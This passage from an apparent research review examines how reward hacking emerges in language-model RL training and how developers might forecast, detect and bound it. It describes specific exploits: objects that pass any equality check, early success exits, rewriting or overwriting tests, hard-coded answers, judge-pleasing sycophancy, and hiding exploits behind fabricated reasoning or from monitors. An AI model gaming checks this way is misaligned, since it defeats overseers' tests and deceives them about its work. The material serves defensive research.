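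Sampling more responses per prompt made reward hacking begin earlier. It gives the policy more chances to discover a rare hack, but those extra chances probably bring onset forward by only about three steps here, since the first attempt should come after about four steps even with 16 responses per prompt.

Faster growth may explain more of the difference. In a group of G responses where one hacks successfully and the rest fail, the hack's advantage is √(G − 1). If the trainer averages over responses, a rare hack with propensity p receives an average reinforcement of about p√(G − 1) per prompt. Raising G from 16 to 64 roughly doubles this reinforcement, at least until several hacks appear in the same group.

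Ordering prompts from easy to hard, a common choice in training, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. This order leaves the hard prompts until late in the run, when few correct responses compete with the hacks. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploits take over only on hard problems. They cite similar evidence from CATCH, another test environment for coding models, where the difficulty of earning reward affected when hacking emerged.

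As mentioned earlier, a higher starting hack rate doesn't always mean an earlier onset. In Prime Intellect's experiments, rarer planted words generally took longer to spread, but those runs shared one prompt and the same settings. When growth rates also differ, they can outweigh the starting rates. By the earlier formula for logistic growth, an exploit that starts at 0.1% and grows at r = 0.1 reaches half of responses after 69 steps, while one that starts at 1% but grows half as fast takes 92.

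Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose an order of prompts. They designed a set of orders by hand, simulated them, and trained real models with the four most promising. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, so onset that would have come at step 100 might come at almost step 200. The models also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before onset.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay came from the simulator. The researchers designed all the candidates to delay hacking, and they didn't train with the ones SimHack rejected, which might have done nearly as well. The rank correlation between simulated and real onset across the eight orders was 0.79, but a forecaster who knew only that the four new orders would delay hacking longer than the four standard ones, and ranked the orders within each group at random, would score about 0.76 on average. Training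 with a few rejected orders would settle the question.

### Exploits missing from the reference runs

SimHack requires a detector that can label each response as a hack or not. A developer with such a detector could also watch the hack rate during training and stop when it rises, so the forecast is mainly useful for choosing a recipe and planning how long to train. The developer could also penalise every detected hack, but Deng and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to hide its hacking.

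The reference runs must come from the same environment and use the same pool of prompts, because SimHack learns separate numbers for each prompt and cannot make predictions for a new one. This restriction may not be permanent, since GPTfluence, a successor to *Simfluence*, can handle new training examples. A small reference model may also be unable to carry out an exploit that a larger one discovers, in which case its runs would contain no examples of the exploit to learn from.

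All the error figures above come from overwritten tests. For hard-coded answers, Deng and colleagues show only plots that compare simulated and real runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a harder case, a medical conversation environment that partly rewards the model for sycophancy. Sycophancy comes in degrees, so the forecast onset would depend on the detector's threshold.

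An unknown exploit would fall into the "anything else" category. SimHack would count it as an ordinary failure and underestimate how often responses that use it earn a reward. The forecast for the known exploit might still be right, but the unknown one could be widespread in the run long before the predicted date.

SimHack has difficulty even with a known exploit if the exploit doesn't appear in the samples from the starting policy. The estimated probability is then zero, which has no defined logarithm, so SimHack replaces it with a small positive value. This probably mattered little in the published test. If every prompt had the average hack rate of 0.09%, about 40% of prompts would show no hacks in 1,024 responses, but the first hacks would come from the others within a few steps.

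If no prompt shows a hack, this substitute value largely determines the forecast of discovery. With a value of one in 10,000 on every prompt, 99% of simulated 200-step runs would draw a hack. With one in a million, 5% would, and with one in 100 million, 0.05% would. The simulator would produce a neat distribution of onset times from the same data in each case.

Other ways of handling zeros have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which in effect adds half an observation to the count. Applied separately to each prompt, it would turn zero hacks in 1,024 responses into an estimated rate of about 0.05%, which is almost 500 times too high if the true rate is one in a million.

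The simulated spread also leaves out uncertainty about the starting probabilities. All 100 simulations use the same estimates of these probabilities and the same fitted effects, so they differ only in which responses they draw. For a very rare exploit, uncertainty about the starting probability could matter more than chance in the draws. A developer could account for this by giving each simulation a different starting probability, chosen from the range consistent with the samples. The forecast would be wider and reflect the uncertainty better, but it would still depend on which very low probabilities the developer considered plausible.

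SimHack's error figures come from growth-limited runs, in which hacks appeared within a few steps, so it hasn't been tested on discovery-limited runs, where the argument against forecasting is strongest. The simulator could in principle reproduce the long and variable wait for the first reward in those runs, because it draws responses at random. But it would need an accurate estimate of a propensity too small to measure, and reference runs in which the exploit had already appeared.

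## Signals from the model before hacking becomes frequent

SimHack makes its forecast before training starts. A developer can also test the model during training, in the hope that something about it changes before the reward does. A signal that rises before an exploit has earned any reward would help to predict discovery, which is a matter of chance according to the argument against forecasting. If it rises later, between discovery and onset, it shows only that the exploit has begun to spread. Exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs earned hundreds of rewards before onset, so a signal could rise a hundred steps before onset and still come after discovery.

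### Showing the same solutions to successive checkpoints

Beigi and colleagues trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program early with a success code, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A complete set of tests measured the true reward, but the model was not trained on that reward.

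The researchers looked for a capability they call PRIME, short for Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation. It has three components:

- correctness self-assessment, or whether the model can tell if a solution does the task
- proxy recognition, or whether it can predict what a flawed test program will accept
- exploit reasoning, or whether it can explain how a solution could pass the tests without doing the task.

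To measure these, they assembled a fixed set of problems, each with an honest solution, a failed one or a hack. A hack scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones. They showed the same set, without test results, to successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and asked one question for each component. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and people who checked 600 of the grades agreed with 92% of them. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three answers earned at least 4. Because the solutions never change, a rise in the score must come from a change in the model.

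The questions contain strong hints about the exploit. One includes the phrase "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness", and another is about how the solution could pass such a test while failing the task. The score therefore measures whether the model can explain an exploit that someone shows it. A model could do this well and still be very unlikely to think of the exploit while solving a problem.

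### A lead of about 40 steps

During training, the share of solutions that passed the proxy rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. All three components crossed their thresholds well before hacking became frequent.

| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment passes 0.25 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition passes 0.25 | 47 |
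| Exploit reasoning passes 0.25 | 103 |
| PRIME score passes 35% | 124 |
| Hack rate is at least 25% at two successive evaluations | 164 |

The 40-step lead runs from when the score reaches 35% to when the hack rate reaches 25%. Judging by the other values the researchers report, using a 25% threshold for both would lengthen the lead to about 50 steps.

A lower threshold for the hack rate would greatly shorten the PRIME score's lead. The hack rate was about 25% at step 164 and 40% at step 180, and it levelled off near 65%. A logistic curve through these values puts it at roughly 1% at step 103, 2% at step 113 and 4% at step 124. If that extrapolation is right, a developer who could recognise hacks and raised the alarm at 2% would have had slightly more notice than the PRIME score gave. The score's advantage is that it needs labels only for a fixed set of solutions, not for new responses at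 every step.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the score helps predict later hacking when the current hack rate is already known. They grouped 200 pre-onset checkpoints by score and current hack rate, then recorded the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Hack rate 20 steps later, low PRIME score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
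| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The top row is the easiest to explain without the score, although it looks the most impressive. Its high-scoring checkpoints hacked in fewer than 5% of responses, but 20 steps later they were hacking in 37%. Growth fast enough to take a run from just under 5% to 37% in 20 steps would take a run at 0.3% to only 5%. The "below 5%" group could contain both kinds of run, so differences in the current hack rate might account for the whole row.

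The other two rows are better evidence. Growth at that speed would take any run above 5% to at least 37%, yet the checkpoints with low scores reached only 12% and 25%. The score seems to distinguish runs where hacking is spreading from those where it has stalled. The recent trend in the hack rate might do this equally well, but the researchers compared the score only with the current rate.

A threshold that works for one model may not suit another. Of the seven models Beigi and colleagues trained, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest final score (82%) and a final hack rate of 48%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower (78%) but hacked more often (65%).

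### Exploits were already earning rewards

One example from Beigi and colleagues shows that the first rewarded exploit occurred by step 40, though they do not report exactly when. When asked for a sorted list, the model sorted it honestly at step 20, but at step 40 it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and the proxy accepted it. Exploit reasoning passed its threshold about 60 steps later. The PRIME score stayed near 15%, its level in an honest model, until roughly step 100, so its main rise began well after the model discovered the exploit.

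Correctness self-assessment passed its threshold before step 40, but it isn't specific to exploits. A model that is getting better at programming should also get better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Proxy recognition passed its threshold at step 47, too close to the example to show which came first.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, provides separate evidence that a model can discover an exploit without a high PRIME score. It finished training with a score of only 10%, but 8% of its responses were hacks. It had found at least one exploit and earned rewards with it, although hacks never made up most of its responses.

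The rewards may even have caused the score to rise, because a model that keeps getting full marks for a strange object has a chance to learn what the tests fail to check. The model's reasoning about the fixed hacks changed in a way that fits this explanation and suggests that it used the exploit before recognizing it as one. At step 40, it reasoned as though the hack was a correct solution in 82% of cases and acknowledged that the hack was wrong in 11%. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%.

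The model kept that understanding even after hacking was no longer rewarded. At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on the true reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed at about 73%. So a model can have a high PRIME score and rarely hack if the loophole is closed.

After 80 steps on the true reward, they restored the flawed proxy, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Most of that difference probably comes from the starting point, because the copy was still hacking in 3% of responses. On the logistic curve above, the original run took about 44 steps to get from 3% to 25%, so the retained knowledge may have only halved the time from that point.

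In another branch, the researchers closed all three loopholes at step 180, and the score again stayed at 73%. Because that model had already learned to hack, the branch can't show whether the score would also rise in a run that never had a loophole. Without such a control, greater skill at reading code might explain some of the rise.

### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, might change before its answers do. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the activations that corresponded to the three components. The components appeared in the activations at steps 22, 43 and 96, four to seven steps earlier than in the model's answers. But the researchers derived these directions from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking already dominated, so a developer could use them to monitor a second run of the same kind but not the first.

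Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions when it hacks, but we can infer little from it about how the model found the exploit, because the directions come from a model that already hacked often.

*From Rebound to Remedy* finds a direction for taking shortcuts without needing a hacking model. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, such as closing support tickets with or without fixing the problem. They used 60 pairs to find the direction and the other 20 to check it. In the coding runs with overwritten tests, the direction separated hacks from other responses with a score of 97%, where guessing gives 50%. The direction stayed flat in runs without the loophole, a control that the PRIME score lacks.

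However, the average shortcut score rose together with the hack rate, and *From Rebound to Remedy* does not report that it rose first. The score can be used to detect hacking without any examples of it, which could help with unfamiliar exploits, but only once the model has started to use them.

In the same runs, the failed early attempts to rewrite the tests were a warning that could be seen without access to activations. They showed which exploit to expect, but they didn't always lead to hacking. Whether and when the exploit took over depended on how much reward the models got from honest solutions. When the researchers made the problems easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B returned to rewriting the tests. The researchers also limited how many correct responses per step could contribute to training, and successful hacking began sooner when the limit was lower.

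*Steering RL Training* gives more tentative evidence of an early internal signal. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise hacks and penalised the responses it flagged. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet the model did not hack in any run. The model did hack in one run in three with the earlier monitor, which was deliberately wrong 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that the probe might detect precursors of hacking.

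A simpler explanation is that most of the probe's mistakes were false alarms. It would then have let fewer hacks earn a reward than the deliberately flawed monitor, which missed about one hack in ten, even though the probe was less accurate. The researchers could check this by counting the hacks each monitor missed.

### Forcing rare reasoning to occur

EleutherAI tried to measure how likely a model was to use an exploit when the probability was still too low for the exploit to show up in ordinary samples. It used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. Developers can also apply this method to a model that is no longer training.

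The researchers force the rare reasoning to occur and then correct for how unlikely it was. They write the opening words of the model's reasoning, choosing words that tend to lead to an exploit, and let the model continue. They weight each resulting exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself and q is the probability that the source of the openings produces that opening.

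Suppose the source produces a certain opening once in 100 attempts, while the model would write it once in a million. Each exploit after that opening counts as 0.0001, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model exploits the checker in 4% of its continuations, the opening adds 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.0001, or four in 100 million, to the estimate. This matches the probability that the model would write the opening itself and then exploit the checker, which is one in a million times 4%.

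The method works best with openings that the model could plausibly have written. EleutherAI therefore fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning. They then let the donor reason and used the first few words of its reasoning as openings. At the first checkpoint, the model under test was about 440,000 times as likely to produce a typical five-word opening from the donor as one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The donor's openings also led to exploits in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet's.

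The test used GPT-OSS 20B from the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. EleutherAI chose supervised fine-tuning because it gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning and allowed many more experiments.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate in ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
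| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

EleutherAI concludes that the estimates at the first three checkpoints were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of about 1,000 while the actual rate rose. The ordinary samples at checkpoint 1 contained only two exploits, but an error in that count could not explain a 100,000-fold gap. Late in training, the estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

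In theory the estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions would be correct. But a few openings can account for nearly all of the true rate, and a single sample can miss them. If 99.9% of the rate comes from openings that the donor writes once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be 1,000 times too low. Each of the early estimates depended on between one and ten successful exploits.

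### What the trend could predict

EleutherAI then asked whether the trend in the estimates could predict which types of exploit the model would eventually use in more than 10% of responses. The researchers measured how steeply the estimate for each type rose over the first few checkpoints. A type that later emerged had a steeper trend than one that didn't in 90% of comparisons with data up to about step 5, and in all comparisons with data up to about step 14. Estimates made with openings written by Claude predicted no better than guessing, at 27% and 52%.

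There were only 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it didn't. Eight of the ten negative cases came from control models trained on unrelated data, which are easy to tell apart from a model trained on exploits. Someone who knew only whether each model had trained on exploits would score 90%, the same as the trend scored at the first cutoff.

The perfect score therefore adds only that, within the model trained on exploits, the trend ranked the six exploits that emerged above the two that didn't. A random ordering of the eight would do this one time in 28. EleutherAI says that two exploits that didn't emerge are too few for confidence, and that predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run would be much harder.

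Four complicated types of exploit did not occur in about 4,000 ordinary samples at any of the first three checkpoints. Their estimated rate was about two in a trillion at checkpoint 1 and 0.08% at checkpoint 25, when the actual rate was 0.1%. The estimates in between were erratic, but they rose before anyone could have seen one of these exploits.

This comes closer than the PRIME score to warning of an exploit before the model discovers it, but EleutherAI's model didn't have to discover anything, since it was learning from worked examples of other exploits. In reinforcement learning, something would have to raise the propensity before the exploit had earned a reward. Another exploit that training already rewards might do this, as when Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to overwrite a test and then began to hard-code answers elsewhere. In that case, the trend might give warning of the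 second exploit, but not of the first.

### Early exploits that look accidental

EleutherAI's estimates failed early in training because the method depends on a model reasoning about an exploit before using it. The researchers searched for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in the reasoning that led to real exploits.

| Checkpoint | Exploits | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
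|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. EleutherAI describes exploits as looking accidental at first and deliberate only later. At checkpoint 6, after the model had trained on only about 24 examples, three of its four exploits contained none of the words.

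The design of the test problems suggests how such accidents could happen. One checker skipped every test if the code contained a certain phrase, even in a comment. Another passed the expected answer to any function that accepted extra arguments. The problem descriptions disguised the hints as debugging output or notes on evaluation. A model could mistake a hint for part of the specification and follow it without trying to cheat.

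A keyword search will miss reasoning that describes an exploit in other words, so some of these cases may have been more deliberate than they looked. There were also only four exploits at checkpoint 6. Still, the pattern matches Beigi and colleagues' example from step 40, in which a different model, trained by reinforcement learning, mistook its own exploit for a correct answer.

Both results support the premise that a model discovers an exploit by chance. In the earlier formula, p = p₀ + sf, the propensity is the sum of accidental exploits (p₀) and those found by deliberate search (sf). The early exploits seem to come mostly from p₀, while openings about cheating measure mostly sf. A rise in deliberate search may therefore indicate that a model is moving toward frequent hacking, even though its first exploits were accidental.

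### Exploits that would escape these signals

The signals weaken the last step of the argument against forecasting, the claim that a flat reward curve leaves a developer without warning. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the signals would have given the developer about 40 steps of warning that the reward curve didn't provide. They don't weaken the premise that discovery is a chance event, because no signal has yet been shown to rise before the first reward in a reinforcement learning run. The evidence for early warning also comes from growth-limited runs, in which the exploit takes a long time to spread after it is discovered.

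If an exploit is very rare, a signal that begins to rise when the model discovers it would stay flat for most of the time before hacking becomes frequent. For example, if a one-in-a-million exploit takes 3,900 steps to find and 80 to spread, the signal would be flat for the first 98% of that time. It would give at most 80 steps of notice, and perhaps almost none if the exploit took over after one or two rewards.

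Unknown exploits are also a difficulty because both methods need examples of hacks, either to show the model when computing the PRIME score or to train EleutherAI's donor. EleutherAI's results give some hope that a donor could help detect exploits related to those it learned, but all the exploits in its experiments were tricks for passing programming tests. These have little in common with the invented "Key context" sections that fooled GPT-4o in Su's experiment.

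Monitoring a model's reasoning fails when the reasoning doesn't mention the exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for cases where the model hides the exploit behind plausible but fabricated reasoning. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploit reasoning a model revealed under direct questioning was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. Some models write no reasoning, including Qwen3-4B in *Steering RL Training*, where the researchers had switched it off to save money.

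Direct questions can also miss reward hacking, since they work only if the model can see what is wrong with the solution. That is reasonable to expect when a program replaces its own tests, but less so for the polite closings that earned a bonus in CHERRL. A model trained in that environment could make the closing a habit without being able to explain, at any checkpoint, that it was exploiting the judge.

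## Bounding the risk from exploits that have not appeared

Before an exploit appears, a developer has only a clean record, which is some number of responses without the exploit. This record limits how high the policy's propensity could plausibly be, but can't show that it is zero. The developer can use that limit to work out how likely the exploit is to turn up in a training run. The limit is weak, since a run that has gone 300 steps without an exploit is still compatible with a 95% chance of discovery in the next 300.

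### What a clean record proves

If the policy's propensity is p, the chance that n independent responses contain no exploit is about e^(−np), the same expression as in the waiting-time model. This chance falls to 5% when np = 3. A propensity above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one exploit in more than 95% of audits of that size, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. For 4,000 clean responses, the bound is 0.075%, or about one in 1,300.

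If the developer then trains for M responses and the propensity stays fixed, the run would contain 3M/n exploits on average at the upper bound. If the audit and the run are equally long, the average is three, and the chance of at least one exploit is 95%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the average must be no more than 0.051, which requires an audit of n = 58M responses. The same factor of 58 separated late discoveries from early ones in the waiting-time model. For a run of 300 steps with 256 responses each, M is 76,800 and the audit would need about 4.5 million clean responses.

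The upper bound is the worst propensity that the record leaves open. A developer might prefer to average over all the plausible propensities, which requires a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each value seemed before the audit. With a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the run stays clean is

(n + 1)/(n + M + 1),

which reaches 95% when n is about 19M. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. The chance is then about √(n/(n + M)), and 9M clean responses are enough.

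A fourth calculation requires no prior. An exploit with a high propensity will probably show up in the audit, and one with a very low propensity probably won't show up in the training run. An exploit is most likely to pass the audit and then appear in training if its propensity is somewhere in between. If n is about 7 times M, the chance of this happening is at most 5%, whatever the propensity. This bound applies before the audit starts, not to the risk that remains after the audit finds no exploit.

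| What the developer keeps at or below 5% | Clean responses needed | For a 300-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery if p is at its 95% upper bound | 58M | 4.5 million |
| Average chance of discovery, uniform prior | 19M | 1.5 million |
| Average chance of discovery, Jeffreys prior | 9M | 710,000 |
| Chance of a clean audit followed by a discovery | 7M | 530,000 |

The uniform prior is hard to defend for a behaviour that nobody has seen, because it treats a propensity between 50% and 60% as just as likely as one between 0% and 10%. A developer might instead treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, but would then have to choose a smallest value. After a clean audit as long as the run, the chance of discovery would be 8% if that value is one in a billion and 4% if it is one in a trillion. For the same audit, the uniform prior gives 50% and the Jeffreys prior gives 29%. All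 four figures are based on the same data, so analysing the audit more carefully can't settle which is right.

All these figures assume that responses are independent. The 4,000 samples that Lyu and colleagues drew covered only 250 problems. If a policy exploited some problems nearly every time and others never, such an audit would be equivalent to only 250 independent draws. Even if it found no exploits, 1.2% of problems could still be vulnerable.

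### Smaller audits for exploits that need many rewards

The factor of 58 applies when one rewarded exploit is enough to cause trouble. If an exploit must be rewarded k times before it spreads, the developer can tolerate a few occurrences in the run. An exploit at the upper bound appears 3M/n times on average, so roughly 3M/k clean responses are enough to keep that average below k.

This rule ignores random variation in how often the exploit appears, which matters when k is small. The table gives the audit size needed to keep the chance of k rewarded exploits at 5%, assuming the propensity is at its upper bound, every exploit earns the reward, and the rate stays constant.

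| Rewards needed (k) | Audit as a multiple of the run | Approximate rule, 3/k | Clean responses for a 300-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 3 | 4.5 million |
| 2 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 650,000 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 42,000 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.03 | 2,700 |
| 300 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 850 |

If an exploit needs two rewards instead of one, the audit needs to be only about a seventh as large. At k = 300, a developer could check fewer responses than the trainer samples in four steps.

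An audit of 4,000 responses, about 5% of a run, could be large enough for Lyu and colleagues to bound the risk from exploits it did not find, because a pattern absent from those samples would probably appear no more than 58 times in the run at its original rate. Training rewarded the leading patterns at up to 3.4 times their starting exposure, and the same increase would raise the total to about 200. That is still below the minimum of 234 rewards that patterns collected before reaching onset.

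The same reasoning guided their choice of judges. If a judge accepts a string 10% of the time and the policy produces it in 4% of responses, the string earns about one reward per step, or 300 in a run. Their deliberately flawed judge had given out roughly that many before exploitation began. No pattern would have earned more than about 50 from Qwen3.8-27B, a judge they excluded.

This shortcut is weak because k comes from runs in which hacking has already occurred. Prime Intellect's planted words spread as though k were about 40, though at a much higher learning rate. If k is 40, the audit would need about 7,600 clean responses, nearly twice as many as Lyu and colleagues drew. For an exploit that takes over after one or two rewards, it would need hundreds of thousands or millions. A developer who has never seen the exploit cannot directly tell which case applies.

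### Estimating the chance of an unknown kind of exploit

A bound of 3/n covers every exploit that the developer's detector can recognise, provided the audit found none. Many audits do find some exploits, and the developer then wants to know how many other kinds remain. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n responses, the chance that the next response contains a new kind is about

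f₁/n.

Suppose an audit of 10,000 responses finds 40 exploits of 12 kinds, and five of those kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next response contains a new kind is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, a training run that samples 256 responses per step would produce a new kind after about eight steps on average.

This works because a response removed at random from the audit stands in for the next one the policy will produce. Its kind is missing from the remaining responses only if it was the sole example, which happens with probability f₁/n.

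The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate and credited it to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image decoder for 12 hours without causing a crash. It tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 execution paths that were each followed by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about eight in 10 million.

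Böhme also shows why the time since the last discovery is a poor substitute. A single lucky input resets it to zero, so an estimate based on it could change by four orders of magnitude within seconds. A developer who judges safety by how long a training run has gone without an observed exploit relies on a similarly noisy measure.

If an audit finds no exploits, no kind of exploit has appeared exactly once, so counting exploits alone gives an estimate of zero. That would make the method useless for rare events. Counting paths as well as crashes solves this problem, because any detectable crash the fuzzer hasn't seen must belong to a combination of path and outcome it hasn't seen either. The chance of a new crash therefore can't exceed the chance of a new combination.

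A developer could try something similar by sorting all responses, including honest ones, by strategy. If 60 strategies appeared only once in 4,000 responses, the chance that the next response would use an unseen strategy would be about 1.5%. This limit is 20 times looser than the 0.075% from the rule of three, but the developer would only have to notice that a response was unusual, without recognising it as an exploit.

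Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose f₁/n as an upper bound on the share of users who will meet an unknown bug after a software release. Calling it a bound is too strong, because the estimate exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

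The estimate is also imprecise at the scale that matters here. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which means that for 10,000 responses the typical error is below one percentage point. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the bound allows one 20 times as large as the 0.05% in the example. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that no method can consistently estimate the total probability of unseen kinds without assumptions about how rare the rare kinds are.

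A changing policy makes the estimate even less reliable. *STADS* notes that the statistical model assumes sampling doesn't substantially change the probabilities, but reinforcement learning is designed to change them. Fuzzing has a mild form of this problem because the fuzzer favours inputs that have led to new discoveries. Ten minutes into one test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and extrapolation predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to this adaptive sampling.

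*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, so it does not cover a stronger attacker. An audit of the starting policy likewise does not cover the later policy, which is in effect a more efficient searcher because training has reinforced whatever earned rewards.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that bugs hidden behind other bugs need no separate treatment, because users must get past the first bug to reach the second, so the second can't affect more users than reach the first. Their claim covers only software in its current state, which for a model would mean a single checkpoint. This limit can rise during training. If an exploit grows from 0.1% of responses to 60%, the limit on any exploit that builds on it also rises 600-fold.

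An incomplete detector causes a different error. If it randomly misses 20% of exploits, the developer can replace 3/n with 3/(0.8n). If it never recognises one kind, such as the invented "Key context" sections in Su's experiment, the record will show no exploits of that kind, however often they occur. Böhme likewise limits his guarantee to errors that the testing tools can identify.

### Extrapolating from the most vulnerable prompts

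An audit that finds no exploits can still help forecast them if it measures the probability of a bad response to each prompt, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Two prompts might both produce clean responses, even though the probability of a bad response is one in 10,000 for one and one in a billion for the other. The distribution of these probabilities can suggest how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a bad response.

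Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of prompts above a given score should fall exponentially for high scores. The logarithm of that share, plotted against the score, is then a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the sample.

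For example, suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so it has been multiplied by two-thirds. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds again. The top prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 1.7%.

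The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The fuller results are less encouraging. Across all combinations of sample size, target size and model, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within an order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. Even with 1,000 prompts, the average error ranged from 1.2 to 1.5 orders, depending on the size of the target set. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that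 fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Each line depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change it considerably.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each prompt once. For a fixed policy and an exploit that always earns its reward, this is the chance of discovery during a run. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. That would still be useful to a developer who has seen no exploits but whose estimate of the risk remains uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

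The method depends on measuring very small probabilities. For a fixed string, the developer can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token (a word fragment), without waiting for the string to appear. This would work for an exploit such as a lone "{". Lyu and colleagues found that exposure remained a better predictor than propensity, whether they measured propensity as a frequency or as a probability. The calculation wouldn't work for overwriting tests, because a model can do that in countless ways.

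When Jones and colleagues counted any response containing a key term as the behaviour, they had to sample each prompt 100 to 500 times. The forecasts were still right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce such responses more often than not. But at least ten prompts had to produce the behaviour during the audit, so this version can't be used when the audit finds no instances of it.

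### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced low-probability estimation as a research problem for language models. The task is to estimate how often a model's output will have some property when random sampling would almost certainly find no example. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample with no examples can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

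They tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The methods had to estimate how often a model would output a particular next token when given random sequences from eight distributions. By running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, they found tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 model runs.

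Two of the methods used importance sampling, as EleutherAI later did for reward hacking, and searched for inputs that made the target token likely. The main alternative extrapolated from the model's activations. It split each set into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

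Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an example of the rare output. They describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input beyond recognition. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A rare exploit could be similarly hard to find if no one can construct a prompt or an opening that leads to it.

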